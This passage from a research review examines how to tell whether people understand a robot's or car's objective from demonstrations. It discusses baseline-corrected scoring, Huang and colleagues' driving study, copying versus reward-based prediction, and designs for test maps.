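Under these assumptions, a participant who learned nothing and drew a straight line would score between about 0.2 and 0.5. The average of 0.81 is well above that range, but the average of 0.51, after demonstrations with four compromises and no changes of direction, might not be. This uncertainty makes it hard to know how much participants understood in any one condition. It doesn't undermine the finding that changes of direction help, because participants got randomly assigned test maps in every condition.

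The ratio is also very sensitive to single tiles. If the best path has a cost of 24, swapping one preferred tile for a disliked one lowers the score to 0.73, while two extra steps on preferred tiles lower it only to 0.92. One careless step onto a rock can therefore look like a serious misunderstanding.

Researchers who have the actual maps don't need such assumptions, because they can score a straight line, a shortest path and random moves with their own program. *CogArena* (2026), a set of ten behavioral experiments for testing AI systems, includes a baseline script that pressed random valid keys. It was run ten times on each experiment and averaged 31.31 points. The score was so far above zero partly because the script always got full marks for reaching the end. After an earlier run showed that random responses met several scoring criteria too easily, the developers tightened, replaced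 or dropped those criteria.

### Correcting a score for its baseline

Once researchers have a baseline, they can rescale scores so that 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect:

corrected score = (observed − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On the delivery robot's ten maps, a participant with 80% has a corrected score of 0.6 if the baseline is a coin toss. If the baseline is "always avoid mud" and the robot takes a detour on eight maps, the corrected score is 0. Narayan used a correction of this form, Cohen's kappa, to check how consistently two people had classified participants' written explanations. They agreed on 78% of the explanations both had read, but kappa was 0.63 because some categories were so common that the two would often have agreed by chance.

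Teachers have long used a version of this correction for multiple-choice exams. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. On 40 questions with four options, someone who guesses throughout can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 0. If everyone answers every question, dividing this score by the number of questions gives the corrected score with a baseline of 1/C, and the correction doesn't change how participants rank.

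It also doesn't remove luck, so a lucky guesser still outscores an unlucky one. And it assumes that people either know the answer or guess among all the options, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls "usually totally implausible". Someone who can eliminate one of four options on 15 questions, and guesses among the rest, will average five right. The formula gives this person 1⅔ points, although they knew none of the answers. People with wrong beliefs can score below zero. Frary therefore warns against treating the result as an estimate of what a person would have scored if guessing were impossible.

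A high baseline also makes the corrected score too sensitive to single answers. If the baseline is 80% on ten maps, each right answer above it adds 0.5 to the corrected score. A participant who knows the objective but misreads one detour map gets 0.5, and so does one who always avoids mud except for a lucky guess on one go-through map. With three careless mistakes, the first participant would get −0.5, below the 0 earned by always avoiding mud. Using five detour maps and five go-through maps brings both simple rules down to 50% and makes each mistake lower the score less.

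For Li and colleagues' robots without a terrain preference, the straight-line baseline is 1, so the formula divides by zero. Better maps would not solve this, because a robot with no preference takes a shortest path everywhere, as someone who ignores the terrain would predict. Evidence of understanding has to come from comparing the same person's forecasts for different robots. A participant who draws direct paths for a robot without a preference, and detours for one that avoids rock, must be responding to the demonstrations. All 90 participants saw both kinds of robot, so a researcher could count how many did this from their individual drawings, but not from the published averages.

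## Do people carry over the objective or the maneuvers they saw?

A score above every baseline shows that participants learned something from the demonstrations, but not what they learned. Suppose a passenger watches a self-driving car speed up and merge in front of another car. The passenger may have learned how the car weighs keeping its distance against keeping its speed, and would expect it to merge behind when the gap ahead is too tight. Or the passenger may have learned only that this car merges in front. Both lessons lead to the same predictions until the car's objective favors merging behind.

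In 2017, Huang and colleagues studied which examples of a car's behavior best teach people its objective, and they tested participants in both kinds of situation. The most informative result was a pattern in the participants' mistakes, which suggests that many were carrying over maneuvers they had seen.

### One objective, several maneuvers

The simulated car drives on a three-lane highway with one other car. It starts in the middle lane and must either move into the right lane or keep driving forward. Huang and colleagues varied this goal and the other car's lane, distance, speed and acceleration, which gave 21,216 scenes. The simulated car's objective is a weighted sum of five features.

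| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the other car | −64 |
| Acceleration (squared) | −0.1 |
| Deviation from the starting speed (squared) | −1 |
| Turning | −0.1 |
| Distance from the goal | −0.5 |

The weight of −64 can't be compared directly with the other weights, because closeness is on a different scale from the other features, which all run from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues describe this car as not overly cautious about other cars.

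The scenes fall into four types, and the car has two possible maneuvers in each.

| Scene type | Situation | Possible maneuvers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | The other car is in the right lane, where this car has to go | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind | 3,536 |
| Braking | The other car is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass | 1,768 |
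| Tailgating | The other car is behind in the same lane | Speed up, or change lanes | 1,768 |
| Other | The cars do not affect each other | Merge, or drive forward | 14,144 |

With these weights, the car merges in front in some scenes and behind in others, and it also uses both maneuvers in braking and tailgating scenes. The remaining two-thirds of the scenes reveal little about the objective, because cars with very different objectives drive the same way when no other car is nearby.

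### Choosing examples for imperfect learners

To choose good examples, Huang and colleagues needed a model of how people learn from them. They started with exact inference, in which the learner rules out every set of weights that would make another trajectory better than the one the car took. They sampled 1,000 possible sets of weights and found a scene in which each set led to a slightly different best trajectory, so an exact learner could identify the objective from that one example.

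People can't see such small differences, so the researchers also tried approximate models. These compare the trajectory the learner watched, ξ, with the best trajectory under some other weights w. If d is the distance between the two, the learner can apply a cutoff:

P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

or make the weights gradually less likely as the distance grows:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λd)

Here τ sets how large a difference the learner ignores, and λ sets how quickly the learner loses belief in the weights. Huang and colleagues measured distance in three ways: the difference in reward under w, the average gap between the car's positions, and whether the maneuvers were the same.

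The choice matters because two trajectories can earn similar rewards but look very different. Suppose someone watches the delivery robot go straight through the mud on its second map. If the mud penalty were 5, the detour would have been only 1 point better. A learner who is bad at comparing rewards might therefore still think the penalty could be 5, while one who compares positions would rule it out because the two routes are so different.

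Two trajectories either share a maneuver or don't, so the cutoff and gradual versions are identical for that measure, leaving five approximate models. For each model, an algorithm repeatedly added the example that most increased the modeled learner's belief in the true weights. It stopped at ten examples, or earlier if no other example would help. The researchers chose values of τ and λ that would let a learner benefit from several examples, rather than fitting them to data from people.

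They first tried the examples on simulated learners. Exact learners did equally well with every set, even one of random scenes. If people were exact learners, it would not have mattered which examples they saw.

### What a score of zero means

The test had six held-out scenes, one for each maneuver in the merging, braking and tailgating types. Participants saw four trajectories for each scene, two per maneuver, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each trajectory matched. The researchers chose the scenes by rejection sampling, drawing them at random and discarding those where the car could not plausibly do a wide variety of things. They also required the wrong trajectories to earn clearly less reward under the car's objective.

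Each answer scored the participant's confidence if it was right and minus the confidence if it was wrong. Someone who is right with probability p and always reports confidence c can therefore expect

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c

| What the participant knows | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and guesses among all four | 25% | −0.5c |
| The maneuver, and guesses between its two trajectories | 50% | 0 |
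| The exact trajectory | 100% | c |
| Nothing, but is sure of the wrong maneuver | 0% | −c |

A score of zero is therefore well above chance, and a group with a negative average may still have learned something. Huang and colleagues plotted the group averages on an axis from −2.5 to 1.5. A participant who was always right with a confidence of 4 would score 4, so no group was reliably and confidently right.

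The score also depends on both accuracy and confidence. Someone who guesses and reports a confidence of 6 will score −3 on average, while someone who guesses and reports 2 will score −1. Examples that made people less confident without teaching them anything would therefore raise their scores. All the study's comparisons between groups use this score, so some of the differences could come from confidence instead of accuracy.

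Scoring each answer in two parts would make the results easier to interpret. In 2024, Gu and colleagues similarly scored predictions of a robot's destination and of its next action separately, as high-level and low-level understanding. In the driving test, one score could record whether the participant chose the right maneuver. The second, used only when they did, could record whether they also chose the right one of that maneuver's two trajectories. Guessing would average 50% on both scores.

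### Better examples, but not more of them

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned them to six groups. One group saw the single example chosen for exact learners, and each of the others saw examples chosen using one of the approximate models. The researchers excluded 30 people who could not name the car's two possible goals at the end, leaving 161 for analysis.

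The model that compared positions and used a cutoff produced the best examples, and people who saw them scored higher than people who saw the exact learner's example (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than exact inference, even though they provided more examples. The distance measure had only a marginal effect (p = 0.07), with positions doing best and rewards worst.

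The result for the best model is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the researchers chose that model from five after seeing the scores. A model can score highest partly by luck, and that luck also inflates its lead over exact inference. Correcting for five comparisons would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the result would not be significant at that level.

Choosing examples carefully is worth the trouble only if they work better than random ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random scenes. They had generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much an exact learner would learn from each, and used the median one. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact learner's example seemed to do worse than the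 random scenes, although in theory it revealed everything about the objective.

The number of examples did not explain these differences. Its correlation with scores was 0.03.

### Seeing one maneuver could be worse than seeing neither

When Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the answers, they found that people tended to do well on a test scene if they had seen an example of the maneuver it required. People who had seen only the opposite maneuver did badly, and worse than people who had seen no examples of either.

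To measure this, the researchers counted the "helpful" examples for each maneuver A, whose opposite is B:

helpful examples for A = number of A examples, if there are any; otherwise, −(number of B examples)

Someone who watched the car merge in front three times and never saw it merge behind has a helpful-example count of 3 for merging in front and −3 for merging behind. The count's correlation with scores was 0.83.

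Participants who simply extend the maneuver they saw would produce this pattern. The table compares their expected scores in merging scenes with those of people who guess and people who know when the car switches. All three groups have the same confidence c, and none can tell apart the two trajectories for a given maneuver.

| What the participant believes | Car merges in front | Car merges behind | Average |
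|---|---|---|---|
| No idea | −0.5c | −0.5c | −0.5c |
| It always merges in front | 0 | −c | −0.5c |
| It merges in front only when the gap is large enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Participants who expect the same maneuver in both scenes gain as much on one as they lose on the other, so their average score is no better than guessing. If watching the car merge in front three times also makes them more confident, their average will be worse than guessing. A researcher who looked only at total scores might conclude that these participants had learned nothing, when they had learned to expect the maneuver too generally.

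The correlation of 0.83 is high, but there are reasons for caution. Huang and colleagues devised the count after noticing the pattern, then tested it on the same answers. They also correlated it with each group's average score on each test scene, which gives only 42 data points (seven groups times six scenes). Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the count would predict one person's answers much less well. The count also combines the benefit of seeing the right maneuver with the harm of seeing only the opposite one, so a large benefit could produce a high correlation even if the harm were small. The researchers did not report a separate significance test for the harm.

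### Showing every maneuver

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on new participants. They extended the best model's examples so that each of the eight maneuvers appeared at least once, and for comparison they made a random set with one scene per maneuver. They recruited 63 people for the two groups and kept 53.

| Examples | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Exact learner's example | 0.025 |
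| Best model | Random scenes | 0.23 |
| Best model, all maneuvers | Random scenes | 0.049 |
| Random scenes, all maneuvers | Random scenes | 0.159 |

The best model's examples beat random scenes only once they covered every maneuver. Huang and colleagues concluded that coverage and a good model of the learner are both useful, because neither alone was enough to beat random scenes. But one set passing the significance threshold while another missed it is weak evidence that the two sets differ, and the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two sets that covered every maneuver. A standard correction for four comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and none of the results would pass. The researchers acknowledge that they did not make this correction.

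They also analyzed all four groups with and without coverage, and reported a marginal benefit from coverage, F(1, 107) = 1.82, p = 0.07. These numbers don't match, since an F of 1.82 would give a p-value of about 0.18. The reported p-value would be correct if 1.82 were a t statistic, so this may be a labeling mistake. The groups without coverage also came from the earlier rounds of recruitment, so participants were not randomly assigned to see every maneuver.

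Even a solid benefit from coverage would not show that people understood the objective better. The six test scenes called for six different maneuvers, and participants who had seen every maneuver had an example to copy for each scene. They still had to decide which example a scene most resembled, but they could do that without knowing how the car weighs distance against speed.

### Did participants ignore the objective?

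The simplest explanation for the mistakes is that participants expected the car to repeat the maneuver they had seen, rather than apply the trade-off behind it. Someone who had worked out exactly how much the car's objective penalizes being close to other cars would not expect it to merge in front regardless of the gap. The results are therefore good evidence that participants did not infer the objective exactly.

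They are weaker evidence that participants were not thinking about the objective at all. Someone who reasons correctly about the objective can also get worse at predicting the opposite maneuver if they notice only the maneuver. Suppose a participant thinks the delivery robot's mud penalty is equally likely to be 0, 1.5, 3 or 10. On a map with a four-step detour, the robot would go through the mud under the first three penalties, so the participant gives the right answer a probability of 75%. The participant then watches the robot take a two-step detour on another map. This rules out 0 and 1.5, so the participant, reasoning correctly, lowers the probability to 50%.

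This happens because a detour puts only a lower limit on the mud penalty. Similarly, someone who notices only that the car merged in front learns that it tolerates that gap, but not how small a gap would make it merge behind. An exact learner avoids this problem because the details of the car's path put both upper and lower limits on the car's weights.

A different choice of examples could help separate the two explanations. Suppose participants watch the car merge in front when the other car is so far back that almost any driver would do the same. Participants who reason about the objective should learn very little from this and keep their previous expectations about tight gaps, while those who copy the maneuver should become more likely to predict merging in front. The driving study had no group that saw only examples like this.

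Huang and colleagues suspected that people partly learn the car's policy directly, but they also suggested two other explanations. People may infer an objective with a richer set of features than the researchers gave the car. For example, a participant might decide that this car likes being in front, which would explain every example of merging ahead but lead to wrong predictions in other scenes. Or people may first decide which maneuver the car will use and then pick the most likely trajectory for it, in which case they would need to see each maneuver at least once. Parekh and colleagues (2024) found that people seem to sort interactions into a few broad patterns, which fits this last explanation well.

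### What the 2019 versions added

In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues conclude that the original models do not fully capture how people extrapolate, and they propose a better one. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang's 2019 doctoral dissertation, describes this model and examines what happens when the assumptions about learners are wrong.

One assumption was that people pay attention to all five features. Huang simulated learners who ignored acceleration or turning, and found that most sets of examples taught them much less because they often couldn't make sense of the car's behavior. In half of the scenes used for teaching, a car whose objective ignored acceleration would have taken a different trajectory, and in 21% it would have used a different maneuver. The set of examples that worked best for learners who ignored acceleration had also worked best for people. Huang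 suggests that participants may have overlooked acceleration too, since it is much harder to notice in a video than from inside a car. This evidence is weak, because the match is only in which set worked best, and people could have learned best from that set for other reasons.

If participants did miss a feature, some of their errors came from not noticing it, rather than from copying maneuvers or reasoning poorly. A passenger who doesn't notice when the car brakes cannot learn that it avoids braking, however many maneuvers they see.

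Huang also simulated learners who were twice as reluctant to rule out weights as the researchers had assumed, and they learned almost nothing from any set of examples. Learners half as reluctant as assumed did well with most of the sets chosen by approximate models. The simulation results therefore depend heavily on τ and λ, which the researchers had set by a rule of thumb.

The new model combines inference about the objective with copying from similar scenes, and predicts a trajectory only if both make it likely. Huang compared each model's predictions with participants' confidence ratings for all four trajectories. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for the five approximate models, 0.40 for copying alone, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the combinations. This suggests that people use both kinds of reasoning, but Huang built the combined model to explain a pattern in these data and then tested it on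 the same participants. The copying part also used the researchers' own list of scene types and maneuvers, which gave it an advantage in explaining an effect they had found using that list.

### Do people extend behavior in simpler tasks?

There appears to be no direct replication of the driving study. Related experiments suggest that people don't always carry over what they have seen, and may do so less when the objective is easy to work out.

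In one experiment from *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 adults saw a map on which a person traveled home from work. The person took the shorter of two routes either twice or eight times, and then a new shortcut opened. Of those who had seen the old route twice, 94% predicted the person would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen it eight times. Most participants clearly weren't just predicting the route they had seen. But they knew where the person was going, and distance was the only apparent drawback of a route, so they had no trade-off to infer. Participants in the driving study, by contrast, had to infer from a handful of clips how five features traded off.

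Participants still leaned more toward the old route after seeing it eight times than after seeing it twice (p < 0.01). Gershman and colleagues interpret this as a belief that people form habits. When they told participants that the person had ignored the shortcut and asked why, 43% of those who had seen two trips mentioned a habit or routine, compared with 57% of those who had seen eight. So predicting a repeat can be a considered judgment about how someone makes decisions. Some participants in the driving study may likewise have thought the car followed a fixed routine, which would be wrong for this car but not an unreasonable guess about a machine.

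Narayan's 2025 study also gives a more favorable picture than the driving study. Most participants who explained their predictions talked about costs and trade-offs. One described "testing my theory of green's value" (green shapes stood for charging stations), but another wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." However, people can count steps and mud tiles on a small grid, which they can't do with a car's closeness or acceleration. Narayan's participants also answered practice questions between demonstrations and saw the right path whenever they made a mistake, so someone who had wrongly repeated a detour on a new map would have found out before the final test. The driving study had no practice questions.

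## Can people predict well from resemblance alone?

Participants in the driving study often seemed to expect the car to repeat a maneuver they had seen, and some tests may let people do well by predicting this way. In resemblance-based prediction, a person recalls the most similar situation in which they have seen the robot act and expects the same action. In reward-based prediction, the person infers the robot's objective and works out which action would best achieve it.

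In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) wrote a computer program for each method and compared both programs with people.

### A program with no idea of reward

Both programs start from a few example states, each with the action the agent took there. The reward program searches for feature weights that would lead the agent to collect, on average, the same total of each feature as in the examples. Several sets of weights may fit, so it picks one by the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the explanation that requires the least assumption beyond the data. It then plans with those weights to predict what the agent will do in other states.

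The copying program has no concept of reward or goals. It calculates the support f(s, a) for each action a in each new state s as a weighted average:

f(s, a) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′, a) / Σ v(s, s′)

Here v(s, s′) is the similarity between two states, and the sums run over all other states. In the example states, f is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the rest. Suppose a patient's blood tests have similarity 0.8 to those of someone who got treatment A, 0.2 to those of someone who got treatment B, and 0 to all others. The program predicts treatment A, though it has no information about what A is for.

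The two programs learn best from different examples. For the reward program, Lage and colleagues used Brown and Niekum's 2018 method to choose short sequences of actions that narrow down the weights. For the copying program, they added one state at a time, each time picking the state that left the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

The researchers then tested 147 people on one of two tasks. In the first, an AI treated simulated HIV patients with one of two drugs, both, or neither, depending on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements, so participants saw only bar graphs labeled with treatments. In the second task, an agent moved around a nine-by-nine grid of tiles in five colors, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points. It could move in four directions or stop.

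Each participant saw examples chosen for one of the two programs, 12 in the HIV task or 24 in the grid task. After three practice questions, they predicted the agent's action in nine new states, with the examples still on screen. The researchers spread the right answers evenly across the possible actions so that favoring one answer would not help much. The table shows the average scores.

| Who predicted | HIV task | Grid task |
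|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Copying program, with its own examples | 67% | 78% |
| Reward program, with its own examples | 78% | 100% |
| Either program, with the other's examples | 33% | 11% or 22% |
| People, with the copying program's examples | 45% | 38% |
| People, with the reward program's examples | 33% | 37% |

Given suitable examples, a copying program that cannot represent an objective scored well above the average participant in every group. It got seven of the nine grid questions right, so a person's score of seven would not be enough to show that they understand the agent.

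These scores are not typical of either method, because the researchers chose examples and test questions on which each program would do well with its own examples and badly with the other's. Across all states outside its examples, the copying program got 89% right in the HIV task and 63% in the grid task. The grid agent's behavior depends on where the valuable tiles are, but the copying program had access only to the colors of a tile and its neighbors.

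On average, people did better than random guessing, with group averages between three and about four correct answers out of nine. But someone guessing at random would get at least four right 17% of the time in the HIV task and 9% of the time in the grid task, so an individual needed five right to pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

### What people said they were doing

At the end of the study, Lage and colleagues asked participants how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar graph. Only one person described reasoning about what the treatments were meant to achieve. Participants also scored significantly higher with the examples chosen for the copying program, which fits these descriptions.

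Participants in the HIV task had little chance to do anything but predict from resemblance. Planning requires knowing how each action changes the situation, and they did not know how the drugs affected the blood measurements. They also had labeled graphs next to the unlabeled ones, which encouraged matching. The result shows that people copy when they cannot plan, but not that they prefer copying to planning.

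In the grid task, which allowed both methods, 15% of participants (11 people) described copying and 27% (20 people) described reasoning about the agent's goal. The goal reasoners scored 66% on average and the copiers 27%, a significant difference, although both groups were small. Participants chose their own methods, so the goal reasoners may also have been more attentive. The remaining descriptions were too vague to classify, and some of these people may have been copying too, including one who reported having no idea except to follow the closest tile with an arrow on it.

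The goal reasoners may not have needed to know much about the objective. Sixteen of the 20 mentioned blue squares, and most of those 16 thought the agent was heading for one, often by the shortest path. Hardly any mentioned another color. If blue was worth 100 points, as the agent's stopping there suggests, heading for a blue square would have been close to the best policy. The agent collects a tile's points at every step it spends there, and each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.95. Staying on a 100-point tile forever is therefore worth 100 / (1 − 0.95) = 2,000 points.

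Suppose a blue tile is two steps away across a −100 tile, or four steps away across tiles worth nothing. The rewards are

Direct route: 0.95 × (−100) + 0.95² × 2,000 = 1,710

Detour: 0.95⁴ × 2,000 ≈ 1,629

The agent would walk straight across the worst kind of tile on the map. Someone who knew only that blue was best would predict this correctly, and would need to know about the other colors mainly to choose between equally short routes. The 66% is therefore good evidence that these participants had identified the agent's main goal, but weak evidence that they knew its trade-offs.

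Copying is also less simple for people than for the program, because people have to decide what counts as similar. In the HIV task, some compared the heights of individual bars and others compared the overall shape of the graph. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, even though they had been told that it navigated only by color. A copying program that compares different features from the ones people use can therefore fail to predict their answers.

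### Does asking for reasons change the answer?

Narayan's thesis, dated May 2025 and posted online in August 2026, contains much more of this kind of evidence. Narayan taught 39 people the delivery and skateboard tasks, giving each of three groups a different kind of practice question. The control group of 14 predicted the robot's path. A second group of 13 predicted the path and explained each prediction. The remaining 12 people saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, and then gave and explained the right path.

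The two groups that gave reasons wrote 363 explanations, and Narayan classified each person by the type they wrote most often. Those who argued mainly from costs and trade-offs still did better than most of the others at the retest a day or so later. But only two people mainly copied, so the comparison is mostly with people who gave hardly any reasons, and we cannot tell from it whether reward-based prediction beats copying.

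The classification may also have overcounted reward-based reasoning, because it included explanations that referred to features, their penalties and their trade-offs. Someone who had copied a detour from memory could have written that the robot avoids yellow squares because the penalty is too high, and would probably have been classified as a reward reasoner. Lage and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they classified "shortest path to blue" as reasoning about rewards.

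Asking for reasons might also change how people think. Studies of classroom learning have found that students who explain their answers often learn more, which is why Narayan tried asking for explanations. A participant who would otherwise have copied a path may look for a reason behind it when asked for one in a text box. If so, the explanations would overstate how often people reason about rewards when they aren't asked to explain.

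Narayan found no significant effect of the type of practice on correct answers, immediately (p = 0.53) or at the retest (p = 0.87). It also had no significant effect on regret, how much people felt they had learned, or how taxing they found the task. At the retest, the two groups that gave reasons improved slightly and the control group got slightly worse, but these differences were not significant. Five of the 13 people who had explained their own predictions did not return for the retest, which makes that group's improvement harder to interpret.

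These results do not rule out an effect. Narayan estimated that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, to detect effects as large as those in earlier work. People can also reason differently and get equal scores, since a person might switch from copying to weighing costs and make just as many mistakes.

People may also misreport what they did. Lage and colleagues asked participants about their method once, after all the predictions, so they had to remember it and sum it up in a sentence or two. Someone who copied a detour can look at the map afterward and find a sensible reason for it. Narayan's participants gave their reasons during practice, not during the final tests, so they could not have invented those reasons to justify their test answers. But some of their explanations were very short or made no sense.

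Researchers can reduce these problems by asking some participants for their reasons only after the final test. They can then compare each person's stated method with their answers to questions where copying and planning lead to different predictions.

### Situations that look alike but need different behavior

An experiment with slot machines shows how to construct such questions. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) had participants watch another player choose between machines that paid out green, blue and red tokens in different proportions. Only one color was valuable at any time, and only the player knew which. On a third of the rounds, participants chose a machine themselves.

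Participants could copy the player by choosing the side the player had recently favored. They could also work out which color the player wanted and choose the machine most likely to produce it. One of the three machines was unavailable on each round, and the researchers varied which one. If the player had just chosen the left-hand machine to get green tokens, the better machine for green might now be on the right.

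Both the player's past choices and the inferred color helped predict what participants did. The best model combined the two methods and gave more weight to inferring the goal when that inference was more reliable. The researchers found this pattern in a group of 30 people, registered their methods and first results, and then found it again in a second group of 30. But participants were choosing for themselves, so the task does not directly show how they would predict someone else's choice.

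People also differ in which method they use. In *Individual differences in autism-like traits are associated with reduced goal emulation*, Wu, Oh and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to samples of 943 and 352 adults. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that the researchers could sort participants into those who mainly copied, mainly inferred the goal, mixed the two, or did neither. A test for copying should therefore include enough questions to classify each participant.

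The same idea works for the delivery robot. Suppose participants see two demonstrations. On an open map, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid one mud tile. On a map full of walls, where avoiding the mud would take six extra steps, it goes through one mud tile. Together, these show the mud penalty is between 2 and 6. The researcher then makes two test maps by adding a wall to the open map and removing one from the walled map, and three more that look like neither demonstration.

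| Test map | Right answer | Copying the map that looks most similar | Comparing only the lengths of detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open map, detour now six steps | Through | Around | Through |
| Walled map, detour now two steps | Around | Through | Around |
| Unfamiliar map, one mud tile, two-step detour | Around | Unclear | Around |
| Unfamiliar map, one mud tile, six-step detour | Through | Unclear | Through |
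| Unfamiliar map, four mud tiles in a row, six-step detour | Around | Unclear | Through |

Someone who predicts from appearance alone gets both altered maps wrong. Someone who weighs the penalty for mud against the number of steps gets both right, even without knowing the exact penalty. Someone who assumes the robot always avoids mud, or always takes the shortest path, gets only one right. If the researcher gives credit only when both answers are right, people who use appearance or either fixed rule score 0, and someone who tosses a coin for each answer succeeds a quarter of the time.

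The unfamiliar maps test the reverse case, where the situation looks new but calls for behavior the participant has already seen. A participant who predicts correctly on the altered maps but not on the unfamiliar ones may understand the trade-off only in settings they recognize. Researchers who test people during teaching can also make questions look unfamiliar to discourage answers from memory.

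The last map is for people who copy a pattern more abstract than appearance. They may have noticed that the robot takes two-step detours and refuses six-step ones, without thinking about the penalty for crossing mud. Even if that penalty is only 2 per tile, crossing the four mud tiles on this map adds 8, so the robot takes the six-step detour. A person who considers only the length of the detour predicts that the robot will cross the mud.

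Researchers still need to find out which maps look alike to participants. They could ask a separate group to match each test map to the most similar demonstration, and use those answers to work out what a copier would predict. They should also make the altered walls easy to see, because someone who misses the change will make the same mistake as a copier.

### People who expect habits

People who expect a robot to repeat itself may be copying its past behavior, or they may know its objective and believe that it acts out of habit. A habit repeats an action that has worked before, while planning uses knowledge of the current situation to choose one. Habits take less effort than planning, but they fail when the situation changes. In a classic experiment that Gershman and colleagues describe, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness. Moderately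 trained rats stopped pressing, while extensively trained rats carried on.

In a 2016 commuting experiment by Gershman and colleagues, most people predicted that the commuter would take a new shortcut. The experiment was in effect a look-alike test. Two follow-up experiments suggest that the wording of the question matters. When the researchers told 51 people that the commuter might have formed a habit, they thought he was more likely to miss the shortcut the longer he had been commuting, with the predicted chance approaching one-half after many days. Another 33 people read instructions that did not mention habits, and the number of days had no significant effect on their predictions.

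A story about door knobs led participants to expect habitual behavior much more strongly. A man has started a new job, and his colleagues warn him that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 when his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned counterclockwise. In the second case, participants leaned slightly toward predicting that he would jam the door, even though they knew that he wanted to open it and which way he needed to turn the knob.

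In another version, his knobs at home always turned counterclockwise. The average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. People also expected more habitual mistakes when he had a lot on his mind. These are sensible beliefs about humans, and Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may apply them more readily to short, routine actions than to finding a route.

A participant in a robot study may think that the robot follows a stored routine. This person could state the mud penalty correctly and still predict that the robot will take its usual detour after a wall has made that detour longer. Researchers can keep such beliefs from looking like ignorance of the objective by telling participants that the robot works out a new route for every map. They should also avoid words such as "usually" and "normally" in the instructions, since these might suggest a habit.

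### Rules that carry over without a reward

People can also predict behavior by finding a general rule. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behavior follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. An observer can use this script to predict what a pedestrian will do without knowing where the pedestrian is going. The researchers had a language model write many short programs that could explain an agent's behavior so far. Their system gave more weight to the programs that best fit that behavior and used them to predict the agent's next actions.

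One of their tests bears on whether copying is enough. The system watched an agent follow a script, such as patrolling counterclockwise, for 20 steps in a grid world, then predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid world without updating its beliefs about the script. It did worse than in the original world but significantly better than the alternatives, including a neural network trained to copy behavior directly. A description like "patrol counterclockwise" still applies after the walls have moved, while a memory of turning left at a particular tile may not.

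The test favored scripts, because the agents were following them. In another part of the study, 25 people watched 20 steps of a person acting out one of these scripts and predicted the next five. Overall, the system was about as accurate as they were. People did better on some tasks, including one in which the person moved all the pink blocks to a corner. Similar accuracy does not show that people were using scripts, and Jha and colleagues leave that question to further research.

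Their results do show that people can predict behavior in a new place without inferring a reward. The delivery robot's behavior also fits a script: count the mud tiles on the straight route, and take the detour if it is no longer than three steps per tile. A participant who knew this script would get all five maps in the table right. On those maps, knowing the script is as good as knowing the objective, because the script includes the trade-off between mud and steps.

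The difference appears when the researcher changes the objective and asks what the robot would do. Suppose each step carried a penalty of 4 instead of 1. The two-step detour would then add 8, which is more than the largest mud penalty that fits the demonstrations, so the robot would go straight through the mud. A participant who thinks in terms of penalties can work this out, but one who knows only the script cannot.

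### When copying is good enough

If the robot will mostly face situations like those people have already seen, a copier may predict it perfectly well. Reward-based prediction takes more effort and brings its own mistakes, since people can miscount steps or overlook a route. Suppose copying gives the right answer in 95% of familiar situations and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while planning is right 85% of the time in both. If a share q of future situations is familiar, copying has an overall accuracy of

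0.95q + 0.40(1 − q)

This is higher than 85% when q is above about 0.82. A warehouse worker who sees a robot do the same rounds every day could easily do better by copying.

The copying program scored 89% across the HIV simulator's other states, which supports this reply because those states came from the same kind of simulated treatment as its examples. But the program also needed the right examples. Its score on the nine test questions fell from 67% to 33% when it used examples chosen for the reward program, although both sets showed the same AI. Future situations have to resemble what the person making the prediction has seen, and someone who has watched a robot for a week may have seen very little of what it does in a year.

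To count as familiar, a situation also has to resemble a demonstration in the ways that affect the robot's behavior. The altered maps look familiar, and a copier will probably feel as confident about them as about the originals, but they count as unfamiliar in the calculation above. So researchers cannot estimate q by asking people whether a situation looks like one they know. They would need to use records of the situations the robot actually meets to check how often the most similar demonstration leads to the right prediction.

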